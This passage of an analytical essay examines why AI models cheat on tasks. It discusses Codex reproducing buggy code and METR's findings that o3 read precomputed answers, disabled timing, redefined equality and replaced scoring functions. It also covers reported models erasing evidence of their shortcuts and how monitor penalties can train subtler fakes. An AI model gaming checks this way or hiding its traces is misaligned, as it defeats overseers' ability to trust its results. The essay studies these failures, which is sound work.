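Codex wrote better code when given correct examples, which shows that it had the ability. The evidence for the second condition is thinner, because Chen and colleagues assumed that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to recognize an instruction to write correct code, and a model that could learn to make a distinction may not make it yet. They thought it unlikely that the bugs had merely confused the model, because its training data, public code from GitHub, was full of similar mistakes.

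Codex had not been through RLHF. It learned to predict code, and a file that begins with bugs usually continues with them, so worse code was the more accurate prediction. The training objective favored the wrong output, and larger models were better at meeting it. The reward explanation predicts the same pattern for RLHF, but the Codex result also shows that a model able to write correct code can fail to do so even before any human has rated its output.

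### Cheating that the model disowns

Early examples of reward hacking fit the explanation that the models were too weak. An agent that exploited the scoring of the boat-racing game CoastRunners did not know what the objects in the game represented or what its designers intended. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that this explanation no longer holds. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and other models long tasks in programming and AI research.

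In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step needed to measure time, so the solution appeared to take almost no time. In other cases, o3 changed what "equals" meant so that any comparison with the right answer succeeded, or replaced the scoring function with one that always gave full marks.

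METR then asked o3 ten times whether the first of these plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to one task, running each wording 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR cautions that o3 could probably tell this story was contrived.

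METR found the behavior in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks, HCAST. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, RE-Bench, where o3 hacked in every run of one task. METR offers several possible reasons. In RE-Bench, the model could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to exploit and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

If the model cheats because the task is difficult, its lack of ability contributes to the cheating but does not excuse it. A model that can write the fast program has less need to fake one. But under Chen and colleagues' definition, the relevant ability is producing an output the user would prefer, and a plain statement that the attempt had failed would probably have qualified.

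Newer models still do this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR studied in the first half of 2026. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two incidents from that study. In one, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole although its instructions ruled out cheating and workarounds. In the other, an OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its result. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports similar behavior in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model took harmful actions in a test, but often called those actions harmful when the institute asked about them separately.

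Much of the training behind this behavior used automated tests, not human ratings. METR notes that its tasks are probably more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than the settings where they use RLHF to teach models to follow instructions. The results therefore do not show that human raters reward cheating. However, METR expects a similar problem wherever a judge decides the reward, because a model can learn to convince the judge instead of doing the work.

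### Knowledge in the answer and knowledge in the act

Someone defending the capability explanation can reply that a model may recognize a hack when asked about it but be unable to use that judgment while writing the code. The question draws attention to the user's intention, which the task may not have done. People also spot mistakes in a finished text that they missed while writing it. On this view, the model is still too weak because it can't apply what it knows during the task.

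The earlier robot experiments, in which models complied with a dangerous task without mentioning hazards that they cite in text, support this reply. A leading question may also make a model answer "no" whatever the plan was. On some tasks o3 defended its hacks, which partly answers this concern, but asking the same question about honest solutions would be a better control.

METR's other results make the reply less convincing for o3. Most runs still contained a hack when o3 was told beforehand that the user didn't want it to cheat. Its explanations in the code also described the trick accurately, including that the scorer's timing calls would no longer work. METR arranged for OpenAI to run a classifier on o3's private reasoning in 2,752 past queries, and OpenAI shared 25 samples, including the 15 that looked most suspicious. The reasoning in these samples closely matched what o3 had described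 openly. So o3 was aware that it was bypassing the scorer. It is less certain that o3 also registered at that moment that the user would object, because METR allows that models may treat such tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

Concealment is stronger evidence that the model knows better. A model that erases the traces of a shortcut acts as though someone would object, and it does so during the task, without being asked about the shortcut. But if a monitor penalized visible shortcuts in training, the policy could simply have learned to remove traces as a habit.

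For made-up answers, the reply was more plausible in 2022 than it is now. Christiano said ChatGPT lacked time to think, but current models have it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate was measured at its maximum reasoning effort, and Carbon's rate was higher at high effort than at medium. If these models made up answers because they failed to check their own uncertainty, more reasoning should have lowered the rates.

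A direct test would have the model write down what the user wants and whether its plan fits before it acts. If the model then stops cheating, it had the knowledge but wasn't using it, and a change of procedure would be enough to fix the problem. If it writes that the user would object and cheats anyway, a lack of available knowledge can't explain the cheating.

### Why knowing better does not identify the cause

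If a model passes that test and knowingly cheats, that is evidence against the capability explanation, but it is consistent with both the reward and generalization explanations, as in the earlier table of tests.

Under the reward explanation, some of the tests used in training had loopholes. The policy exploited them, received full marks for faked results and learned to look for others. Under the generalization explanation, the training tests may have been sound. A policy that aims to do what the user wants would then have earned the same rewards as one that aims to get the highest score. The two would behave differently only on a task like METR's, where there is an easier way to get a high score than doing what the user wants. Either policy could describe the user's wishes accurately, because they differ in how they use that knowledge.

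METR's explanation combines the two. o3 received no reward on METR's tasks, so it cannot have learned to cheat from their scores. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat where cheating did earn reward, and that the habit carried over to similar tasks. In one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that the answers to some programming problems were stored nearby, and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, even though there were no answers to find, because earlier reward could have instilled such a habit.

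Developers can separate the causes more easily, because they can search their training records for hacks that earned reward. They can also close the loopholes and train again. If the new model stops cheating on METR's tasks, the faulty rewards were responsible. If it cheats as before, the policy had learned to pursue the score for its own sake.

Punishing the model when a monitor catches it cheating is both a worse remedy and a worse experiment. Suppose a faked result earns 1 point if nobody notices and loses 1 point if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches 80% of obvious fakes and 10% of subtle ones, an obvious fake earns −0.6 points on average and a subtle one earns 0.8. Training will replace obvious fakes with subtle ones, and METR cites evidence from OpenAI that this can happen. The resulting drop in detected cheating would look like a cure. If the monitor also read the model's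 answers about its own conduct, those answers would become less reliable, because the model would lose reward for admitting to cheating.
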